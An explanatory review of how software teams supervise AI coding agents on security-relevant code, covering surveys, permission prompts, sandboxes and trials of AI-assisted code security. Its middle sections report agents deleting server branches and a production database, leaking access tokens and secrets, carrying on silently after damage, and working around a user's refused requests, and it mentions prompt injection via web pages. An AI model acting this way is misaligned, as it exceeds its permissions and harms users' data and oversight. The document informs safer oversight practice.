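# Working with AI coding agents on security-relevant code: trust, review and responsibility in engineering teams

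## How a code change reaches users when an agent writes it

A coding agent is a system that uses a large language model to plan a software task, edit files and run commands over many steps, with limited human input. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin are examples. Software teams now give such agents work on logins, permissions and passwords, where a mistake can create a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the system should prevent. Team members write less of the code themselves, but they still decide what the agent works on, what limits it has, how to check the code and when to release it.

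Coding agents came after coding assistants, which suggest or explain code while a person stays in charge of each edit. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) places both on a six-level scale modeled on the levels of self-driving cars. At Level 2, a tool such as GitHub Copilot turns a description of a function into code, and the programmer must supervise constantly, like the driver of a partly automated car. At Level 3, the person sets a technical goal, such as adding a cache, and the agent carries out a plan of changes across code and documentation. The driver of a car at this level no longer steers but must be ready to intervene.

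Estimates of how many developers use agents depend on who is surveyed and how. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) compares two of the company's surveys. In its 2025 annual survey, 31% of respondents used AI agents at work. In a smaller survey of 1,100 people in late April 2026, 59% did, and daily use had risen from 14% to 37%. The share who used no AI tools also rose, from 14% to 21%, which suggests that the two groups of respondents differed in ways other than when they were surveyed.

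JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed between May and July 2026 used agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's April survey puts weekly use much lower, at 50%. JetBrains counted only people whose jobs involve programming and weighted their answers by region, employment status and familiarity with its products, among other things. JetBrains also sells coding agents. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) gives the most recent figure, 66%, but this appears to be a share of AI users rather than of all respondents, so it does not continue the series from 31% to 59%. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) adds that people choose to take part in the annual Stack Overflow survey, mostly after seeing it on the company's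 own channels, and that the question about AI use changed in 2026. At least half of developers probably now work with agents every week, and perhaps far more.

### From request to release

A web shop wants to let customers reset forgotten passwords. In the usual design, the customer enters an email address, the shop sends a link containing a long random code (a token), and whoever opens the link can set a new password. While the link works, it gives the same access to the account as the password. Building this feature is therefore a security-relevant task, meaning work on code, settings or dependencies (the outside software a project relies on) whose failure could create or leave a vulnerability.

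A code change starts when a developer types a request such as "let users reset their password by email." The request doesn't specify how long the link works, whether it works twice, whether the page reveals which addresses have accounts, or whether a reset logs out an attacker who is already in the account. The agent's code will settle each of these points, whether or not anyone has thought about them. The developer decides whether to give the task to an agent and which requirements to write down, and both are security decisions.

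The agent then reads the project, forms a plan and starts editing files. Midway it may stop and ask to run a command, read a file or use a tool. A person's decision to allow this is called action approval. For the password reset, the agent might ask to install an email library, or to read the settings file that holds the mail server's password. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that the effects of such actions may never appear in the resulting code. For example, a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a secret. An agent that reads untrusted text, such as a web page, may also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in it. Developers can approve actions one at a time or in advance through settings, but either way they make a security decision that nobody can check later by reading the finished code.

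When the work is ready, the agent or the developer opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others can discuss and check before it joins the project. It shows the changed lines with a title and description, which the agent may also have written. The developer decides whether to read and correct the code before passing it on, and whether to mention the agent. A piece of code's provenance is the record or claim of who or what wrote it. Agent-written code is code that comes mainly from a coding agent, whoever submits it, so a pull request under a developer's name can consist entirely of such code.

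Automatic checks come next. Tests run the code and compare the result with what the team expects. Static analysis inspects the code for known error patterns without running it, and other scanners look for leaked passwords or libraries with known flaws. People decide which checks to install, which failures block a change and who may overrule them. Suppose the agent wrote a test confirming that the link changes the password, but no test opens the link a second time. If the code never cancels a used token, every check still passes. This is a silent defect, an error that the available tests do not reveal. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger in security work generally, where a mistake can get past both tests and static analysis and weaken a system without visible failure.

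In code review, someone other than the author checks a proposed change before it joins the project. This definition is harder to apply when the author is an agent, because the developer who wrote the request may be the only person who looks at the result, and may read it mainly to see whether the feature works. The team has to decide whether that counts as review or whether a second person must read the change, and whether that person needs to know about login security. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird found in 2013 that reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes. At that time, a reviewer could ask the colleague who had written the code, but a colleague who submits an agent's code may not know the answer.

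Merging a pull request means accepting it into the project's code. Someone with permission to merge decides that the evidence for the change is good enough, and may later have to answer for a flaw. Researchers often measure how well agents' work fares by its merge rate, the share of closed pull requests that were merged. This rate measures acceptance rather than quality, since a merged change can contain a vulnerability and a team may close a sound change because it no longer needs the feature.

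Release puts the merged code on the servers that customers use. Some teams release automatically after every merge, which makes the merge the last human decision. Others require a separate approval, or try the feature on a few customers first so they can withdraw it. AI tools seem to play a smaller part at this stage. In the October 2026 results from Stack Overflow, 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in familiar areas and 61% used it to debug, compared with 20% who used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

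### Why findings about assistants may not carry over to agents

Much of the research on how people work with AI-generated code concerns assistants. The developer of the password reset would see an assistant's code a few lines at a time, and accept or change each piece while its purpose was still fresh in mind. An agent would instead deliver a finished change across several files, after running the tests and fixing whatever failed. According to Wu and colleagues, a developer working with an agent must also understand changes across files and sessions, monitor long stretches of work, decide when to step in and answer approval requests.

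Measurements of coding assistants can mislead when applied to agents. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues found in 2024 that programmers using Copilot spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. With an agent, that share could fall, because the developer makes fewer separate judgments, or rise, because the code is less familiar. The effect on security is just as hard to predict. An agent can run a scanner and fix an error that an assistant would have left in place. But the errors that remain are more likely to be ones that no available check detects, and those are the hardest for a reviewer to find.

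Findings that depend more on the person reading the code than on the tool are more likely to hold for agent-written code. Bacchelli and Bird's reviewers had trouble with unfamiliar changes, and Shipi Dhanorkar and colleagues reported in 2026 that developers also found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review. Product names are little help in telling whether a study concerns an assistant or an agent, so one has to look at what the participants did. GitHub Copilot is the standard example of an assistant in the scale by Hassan and colleagues, but it was also the agent that respondents to Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey used most.

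### Older ideas about people and automation

Hassan and colleagues argue that more automation often moves the risk from doing a task badly to supervising it badly. They draw on decades of research, from before coding agents existed, on people who supervise machines.

Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to monitor a system they no longer operate, which can be the hardest part of the job. It also takes away the practice that would prepare them to step in. As Wu and colleagues summarize her argument, people who supervise a system that rarely fails get little practice at noticing when it does. In code review, for example, a developer who used to write login features by hand might know that a reset token must come from a random generator designed for security. An agent writes such code correctly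 for a year, then submits a change that uses an ordinary generator, whose output an attacker could predict. The developer, who has written hardly any code that year, has to spot one wrong function call among several hundred lines.

Reviewers can become less attentive well before they lose skill. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Complacency is insufficient monitoring of a system that has usually worked, and it is most likely when other tasks compete for attention. For example, a reviewer with ten more pull requests waiting might skim the password-reset change because the agent's earlier ones were fine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated result without seeking or weighing other evidence. A reviewer shows it by approving the change because static analysis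 reported nothing, without tracing what happens to a used token.

People sometimes notice that they have started checking AI output less carefully. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 regular users of generative AI described times they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. One recalled checking a system's work at first and then, once it seemed to be doing well, thinking, "Okay, I can offload this. Let it do it." A related problem is habituation, a decline in attention after many similar events that turned out harmless. It is a particular worry with permission prompts because an agent can produce many in one session, and most will be harmless.

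A reviewer can also trust an agent too little and waste hours rewriting sound code. John Lee and Katrina See argued in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that people should aim for calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability on the task at hand justifies. A reviewer with calibrated trust might glance at the layout of the password-reset page, if the agent rarely gets layouts wrong, but read every line that creates, stores or cancels a token.

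Many developers describe their trust as conditional in roughly this way. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of 14,304 respondents said that they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and only 7% that they trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions. That rule is hard to apply to security. A broken layout is obvious on the first visit, but a single-use token that works twice looks normal until somebody abuses it, perhaps months later. Reviewers therefore get little feedback to help them learn how far to trust an agent with such code.

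### The AIDev dataset

Several studies of how agents' pull requests fare use the same dataset, AIDev. Its curated part holds 33,596 pull requests by five widely used agents in popular public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers host and share code. It ends in the third quarter of 2025. Siddiq and colleagues classed about 4% of these pull requests as related to security. Because the dataset records real changes, researchers can see what an agent proposed, how long the maintainers took and whether they merged it, without relying on anyone's memory of how carefully they review.

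It contains no private company code, so it cannot show how a team treats an agent's work on its own payment or login system, where the reviewers are paid staff and may know the code well. It also does not cover later models. Developers' choice of tools has changed since then too. JetBrains found that the share of developers using Claude Code at work rose from 18% in January 2026 to 39% in May–July, while the share using Codex rose from 3% to 16%.

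Authorship is harder to determine. A pull request attributed to an agent may include a person's corrections, and the dataset does not show how much of the code that person changed. The dataset may also omit agent-written code that a developer submits under their own name, with no trace of the agent. It lacks the approvals a developer gave while the agent was working, because a pull request records the proposed code and the discussion about it, but not most of what the agent did to produce that code.

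## Setting an agent's freedom and approving its actions

Evidence on how developers control agents comes mostly from surveys, observation and agent makers' usage records, rather than from pull requests. Before the work starts, developers choose which tasks to hand over and how much the agent may do without asking. While the agent is running, they decide which of its actions to approve.

### Deciding what to delegate

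Developers mostly decide what to build and leave the agent to work out how. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified each decision as the user's or the agent's. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each user message led to about ten actions by the agent. For the password reset, a user might decide that the link expires after an hour while the agent picks the function that generates the token, and either choice can make the feature insecure.

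Wu and colleagues surveyed users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about how much autonomy they grant agents for different kinds of work. They recruited through social media, referrals and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Of 583 submissions, they kept 203. They removed 251 for finishing a 20- to 30-minute questionnaire in under 13 minutes, and others for failing attention checks, sending duplicates or identifying themselves as bots. The remaining respondents had chosen to take part, and half used agents daily, so the results reflect keen users. Their answers also rely on memory and may differ from what they did.

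Respondents rated the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. Testing received a 4 or 5 most often, from 53% of those who rated it. The figure was 39% for security and compliance work, and only planning was lower, at 34%. In a statistical model by Wu and colleagues, differences in how much autonomy developers gave agents overall explained 27.6% of the variance in the ratings (95% confidence interval 22.7–32.7%). Average differences between activities explained 2.1% (0.4–4.8%).

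The remaining 70.3% includes each developer's own pattern across activities and error in the ratings. Individual developers may therefore still adjust their supervision to the task. One might let an agent work freely on tests and watch it closely on login code, while a colleague does the opposite, and the two would cancel out in the averages. But the respondents agreed little on which work needs closer supervision. How closely a team supervises an agent on the password reset could depend more on who takes the task than on the fact that it involves passwords.

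This differs from what developers have said they would accept. Rudrajit Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 448 Microsoft developers, who accepted less autonomy when they had to answer for the outcome of the work. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more in practice. They also suggest that many agents apply one permission setting to a whole session or project, whatever the work.

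High autonomy can still include stopping points. In the same survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Developers stepped in more often because of problems with the task than because of danger. While 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked, 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. This last figure may be lower because such commands are rarer, or because developers are worse at noticing them.

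*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) found closer supervision among experienced developers. The researchers observed 13 developers for 45 minutes each between August and October 2025, and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years of professional experience. The 11 who were building new features all controlled the design, most by writing the plan themselves. Nine developers working within their own expertise reviewed every change the agent made.

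Three developers with unfamiliar tasks let the agent lead. They watched its decisions and tried out the program, but did not necessarily read the code. One of them, who was building a login system, reviewed the plan and refused some of the outside libraries that the agent tried to install. Both precautions are useful, but neither would reveal a mistake in the login code itself. Even this level of care may be unusual, because the 13 developers knew that researchers were watching, and the survey went to people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, of whom 6% replied.

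Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, adapted an older model of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots. They observed 19 developers working on their own tasks and asked them to draw their workflows. In their framework, a developer plans, monitors the agent or waits, and then reviews the result. If something is wrong, the developer corrects the agent or fixes the code by hand, and may update the project's written guidance for next time. Waiting is a separate stage because developers often turned to something else while the agent ran, such as other work or YouTube in one participant's case.

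Park and colleagues also read 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, in which developers described planning in more detail so that they could spend less time monitoring. Some listed the files an agent could change and what it must not touch. A better plan can prevent misunderstandings, but nobody is watching the agent's commands while it works. If a permission request arrives, the developer is busy with another task, which is when Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency most likely.

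### What can go wrong before any code reaches review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal log of agent misbehavior in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches." Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, and developers keep some on their own computers and others on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server and deleted those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the local ones. A reviewer could have found the next pull request flawless and seen no sign of the deletion.

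The log also records an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and another that tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness, in which the agent pursues the user's goal but takes steps the user would not have approved. Replit's agent deleted a customer's production database in July 2025. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes that loss to settings that let the agent write to live data during a development task.

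*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files. In 207 of them, someone suffered harm or demonstrated an attack. Agents overwrote files in 44% of these cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project, where a review of the project's code would not find it.

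Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described a permanent loss, total or partial. The agent often gave no warning. In 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a session without problems, so these reports show how agents cause damage but not how often.

### How closely developers look before approving

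Wu and colleagues asked respondents how often they approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was highest, at 36%, for letting the agent use the internet, outside services or connected tools, and lowest, at 21%, for letting it read secrets or other sensitive files. Skipping close review can be sensible for familiar, harmless actions, but it is hard to justify when the agent would be reading files that hold passwords.

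Developers who reviewed code carefully were only slightly more careful about approving an agent's actions. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and the sample is too small to rule out a moderate link in either direction.

Reviewing code and approving actions call for different judgments. A reviewer can study changed lines and return to them later, whereas someone answering an approval prompt has to predict, in the middle of a task, what a command will do. Still, the habit of inspecting changes line by line seemed to carry over, as people who did so were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including reading secrets and running destructive commands.

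Developers who gave agents more freedom did not make up for it with more safeguards or closer attention to prompts. In 48 of 77 pairings of an activity with a type of action, developers who gave agents more autonomy in that activity also approved more actions of that type without close review. For security and compliance work, this link held for all seven types of action.

Respondents who knew about the dangers tended to be less cautious. Nearly three-quarters knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as code with passwords written into it. Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for recruitment channel and for how often and how long people had used agents, the odds of often approving without close review were still 2.76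 times as high among those who knew of a problem (95% confidence interval 1.32–5.78).

Heavier use could explain the link, since people who use agents more may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. But adjusting for use barely lowered the odds ratio, which had been 3.02 before, and this suggests that heavier use is not the whole explanation. The measures of use were rough, however, and counted both someone who runs one short session a day and someone who runs several agents all day as daily users.

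Developers who approve freely may also see more go wrong, which would reverse cause and effect. Better-informed developers may have switched from relying on prompts to watching the agent's output. Some people also tick more boxes in any questionnaire, although the result held when Wu and colleagues left out the 12 people who gave the same answer for all seven types. The finding gives a team little reason to expect that warnings alone will make its members read prompts, but it is not evidence that learning about incidents makes people careless.

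In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Nearly half (48%) said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. Most checked more closely when the agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges (77%) or when the request was unexpected (64%).

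Some 62% would also never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it administrator rights. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access. Read-only access helps prevent damage to files, but reading a secret is enough to expose it. In the password-reset project, a request to read the settings file looks harmless unless the developer remembers that the file contains the mail server's password.

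A third of respondents also said they had become less careful about requests over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a more reassuring interpretation. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

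That may be true of supervision in general, but it is less informative about security. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include stopping a dangerous action. Interrupting also comes too late for actions that take effect immediately. For example, stopping an agent after it has read a password does not undo the exposure.

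### Ways to approve actions

Users can control a coding agent's actions in several ways, and can combine them. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 16 let users limit which files or services the agent could reach, 15 asked for approval during the work and 14 accepted written rules. These methods differ in how much of the user's attention they need and in what they leave unchecked.

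| Design | Cost in attention | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Frequent interruptions, sometimes dozens in one task | Effects that the prompt does not show, and requests that a tired person accepts |
| Set a standing rule | Some thought at the start, then very little | Later actions that fit the rule but not the task |
| Approve the whole plan | One careful reading before work starts | Details that the plan leaves out, and departures from it |
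| Stop only risky actions | Occasional interruptions | Dangerous actions that the check mistakes for safe ones |
| Use a sandbox, an isolated workspace | Setup, and changes whenever a task needs more access | Damage to anything inside the sandbox, and misuse of any secret kept there |

#### Approving each action

An agent that asks before every action lets a person stop any one of them, but people tire of answering so many requests. Researchers call this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so a high rate alone does not prove carelessness.

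In a more direct experiment from the same report, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through a coding session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's testers had no project of their own at stake, and developers protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also had a reason to make manual approval look bad, because it was about to replace most prompts with an automated check. People did much better in an experiment in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Those who approved actions one by one stopped 60% of the ones that went beyond what the agent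 should have done. But their only job was to supervise, whereas Anthropic's testers were in the middle of coding, as a developer would be.

Even an attentive person can approve the wrong action. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which the prompt showed a command but did not explain its effects well enough. For instance, a short request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Refusing a request may also fail to stop the agent from trying another way. After one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on differently. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still keeping to the limit. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let people indicate whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

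#### Setting standing rules

Developers can use a standing rule to answer an agent's requests in advance, for example by letting it run the project's tests at any time. A narrow rule like this removes many prompts at little risk, but people often write broad ones. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026 about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule that allowed some shell commands (text commands that control a computer). Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

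A setting changed for one task can also stay in effect after the task is done. According to one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Writing rules more carefully may not be enough to stop an agent from overreaching. In the first 94 valid responses to Yan's experiment, the share of overreaching actions that people blocked was 25 percentage points lower among those who wrote four rules in advance than among those who approved each action. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the full experiment found a gap in the same direction. The people who wrote rules set most of them to "ask," so they still had to decide when prompted, and they approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw.

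It also matters whether the software enforces a rule or the agent merely reads it. Many products accept instructions in a text file, such as "never edit the production settings," and leave the agent to follow them. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which an agent failed to follow an instruction. In 28 of them, the instruction had dropped out, during a long session, of the material the agent was working from.

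Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) built Hedwig, an agent that separates hard limits, which the program enforces, from softer guidance for the model. Hedwig also learns when to ask from a developer's past decisions. In a small test using synthetic developer decisions, a cautious developer would have wanted to see four of 11 file changes. Hedwig stopped at all four and at two others, while Claude Code, with the same preferences in its instruction file, stopped at two. With real developers, an agent may learn from approvals given out of fatigue, and Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as a lasting preference.

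#### Approving the plan

People seem to read plans more critically than permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Plans give people more to disagree with, which must explain part of the difference. They also arrive less often and at a natural pause. In a survey by Shukla and colleagues, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred the agent to check in at key milestones.

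For the password reset, a plan is useful for settling how long the link works and whether a reset ends other sessions. It is less useful for judging individual actions, because it might list "connect to the mail server" but omit that the agent will open the file with the live password. As one of Park and colleagues' participants put it, the agent fills some gaps "by guessing," and those gaps show only at review.

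#### Stopping only risky actions

A separate check can let routine actions through and stop dangerous ones. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews an action before it runs. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking a person for approval.

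In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found no product that relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. This happened during Wu and colleagues' survey, in which 79% of respondents used Claude Code, so some may have been seeing far fewer approval prompts when they answered.

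Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to its 1,053 testers. It did somewhat worse in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, missing 17%. That version blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Asking an agent to clean up a pull request, for example, does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

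Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so different kinds of work may explain part of the gap.

These results suggest that an automated check works better than a distracted person, but they all come from Anthropic, which sells the check. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems. In the design it first described, the agent could read and edit files inside the project without the second model checking first, so this design protects more against an agent sending a password elsewhere than against it reading the password.

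#### Limiting what the agent can reach

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do without anyone having to judge each command. It works well when the agent can do the whole task inside it, but agents often need outside files or network access. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that blocked tests and builds, where repeated requests to work outside the sandbox led users to turn it off. Even inside the sandbox, an agent can still delete the project's own files.

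Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent can also inspect the effects of each command and undo them. In 11 tests with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual setup and needed less input from the user. The system asks before the agent opens sensitive files, because nothing can undo a read. It covers only files, so it doesn't protect against a command sent to a remote database.

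For the password reset, a team could keep the live mail password off the machine where the agent works and give the agent an account that sends only test messages. A careless approval could then expose only the test account. The whole team has to agree to this, because even one developer who runs the agent with access to the live password puts it at risk. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on which actions agents can take freely, which need approval and who checks the effects. They also recommend keeping a record of what agents do, which only 20% of their respondents did. If an agent opens the wrong settings file, the team can use the record to see which passwords to change.

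## Writing security-sensitive code with an agent

Limiting what an agent can do protects files and passwords, but the code it writes may still be insecure. Since 2022, researchers have run trials comparing people who write security-sensitive code with AI coding assistants to people who write it without them. The evidence on agents comes instead from logs of real projects and from an experiment in which nobody edited the agents' code.

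### The early trials

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) gave 47 people five short programming tasks, each with a common security trap. About 85% were students and the rest were professionals. The study randomly assigned 33 of them an assistant based on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web.

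The assisted group gave fewer secure answers on four of the five tasks. One task was to write a function that adds a student's name and age to a database. If the function pastes the name straight into the database command, an attacker can enter a command in place of a name. This flaw, SQL injection, appeared in 36% of the assisted group's answers and 7% of the control group's (one person out of 14). When asked to sign a message so that others could check who sent it, 3% of the assisted group wrote secure code, compared with 21% of the control group. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the assisted group's disadvantage narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

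On every task, the assisted group also rated its answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated its own. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without. In the assisted group, people who wrote secure code trusted the assistant less than those who wrote insecure code did. Distrust may have led them to check more carefully, or they may have known enough to see the assistant's mistakes.

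*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found little difference in security between code written with and without an AI assistant. In the study, 58 people, nearly all students, had two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C. Programmers manage memory themselves in C, so a mistake might let a long item name overwrite other data. Half of the participants got suggestions from a Codex model as they typed. Three researchers then read every program without knowing which participants had the assistant.

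The assisted group's rate of serious security bugs was at most 10% higher than the control group's. Sandoval and colleagues took this margin from medical trials, where researchers use it to check that a treatment's side effects are acceptable. The result rules out a large increase in the rate but not a small one. The rates are per line and per function, and the assisted group wrote about 13% more lines, so the same rate per line would mean more bugs in total. Of the bugs in the assisted group's code, 63% were in code that people had written themselves and 36% in suggestions they had accepted.

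The tasks probably explain much of the difference between the trials' results. Most of Perry and colleagues' tasks depended on specific security knowledge, such as which encryption method is safe. The assistant often supplied working code that didn't reflect this knowledge, and people who might otherwise have looked it up had less reason to. In the shopping-list program, the security risks came from managing memory, which students got wrong with or without an assistant. Perry and colleagues' C task also showed no clear difference between the two groups, which fits this explanation.

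The studies also differed in the kind of help participants got and in how their code was scored. Perry and colleagues' participants asked for code in a separate panel and could copy in a whole function, which is closer to how an agent works. Sandoval and colleagues' participants saw suggestions a few lines at a time. Perry and colleagues graded an entire answer as insecure if it contained one unsafe database command, whereas a similar mistake in the shopping-list trial would have counted as one more bug in a long program.

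### Freelancers building a login system with Gemini

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer assistant on a task closer to everyday work. The researchers recruited freelance developers through Upwork and analyzed 159 of them, in three groups of 53. One group worked without AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini and one used the paid version. Each participant wrote the parts of a website that let users register, log in and save links. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security. Participants had two days and spent 144 minutes on average.

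Two researchers checked the 138 working submissions and scored each from 0 to 5, with one point for storing passwords safely and one for avoiding each of four flaws. The flaws were SQL injection, missing checks on user input, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. In cross-site scripting, a site runs code that an attacker has entered as ordinary text. In cross-site request forgery, another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend.

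| Working submissions | No AI (47) | Free Gemini (41) | Paid Gemini (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Missing input checks | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Average score out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |

The differences in score between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.077). After adjustment for experience and other factors, people with paid Gemini met an estimated 46% of the requirements, compared with 36% for those without AI, but this gap was also just short of significance (p = 0.065). The trial is better read as weak evidence of a modest benefit than as evidence that Gemini made no difference. Jost and colleagues also removed 30 people for using the wrong tools and then left out submissions that didn't work, which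 may have made the groups less comparable.

The clearest gain was in storing passwords, a problem many developers know about, though one participant reported that Gemini's first answers "tried storing them in plain text." Almost every submission in all three groups was vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, and only four participants mentioned doing anything to prevent it.

More experienced programmers wrote somewhat more secure code. In their text, Jost and colleagues report that the odds of meeting a requirement were 43% higher with about five more years of experience, but their results table gives 23% for the same effect. The correlation between experience and score was weak (0.20). They conclude that Gemini cannot fully replace programming experience, but their statistical model does not test whether experience mattered more or less for people who used Gemini.

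Security experience brought no measurable advantage. Participants who reported some averaged 1.95 points and those who reported none averaged 2.20, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI the two groups scored almost the same, while with paid Gemini the group without experience did better (2.68 against 2.00). Jost and colleagues suggest that security experience may have made some people overconfident. But they counted anything from a short course to a job in security as experience, so many of these participants may have known little about protecting a login page.

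Paid users of Gemini did not trust it more than free users did to write secure code. Their trust averaged 4.06 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.20 among free users. Participants overestimated the security of their own work with or without AI. They rated it at 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini, although the average submission in every group met fewer than half of the requirements.

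### Professionals using Copilot with Java security tools

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 professional developers on two Java security interfaces, sets of ready-made functions for jobs such as encryption. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox using Google's version of OAuth, a system that lets an app access someone's account without learning the password. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other without AI. The researchers told the developers in advance that security would be assessed.

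Copilot made the Gmail task much easier. 20 of 22 developers produced working code with it, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of 22 without it, in 62 minutes. Everyone completed the connection task.

None of the working or nearly working solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, 18 of 22 developers with Copilot and 19 of 22 without it either chose an outdated version of the encryption protocol or didn't specify one. None of their programs checked that the server's certificate, its proof of identity, matched the server's name, so an attacker with a certificate for a different site could have intercepted the connection. In the Gmail task, everyone left out a random value that ties Google's reply to the user session that requested it.

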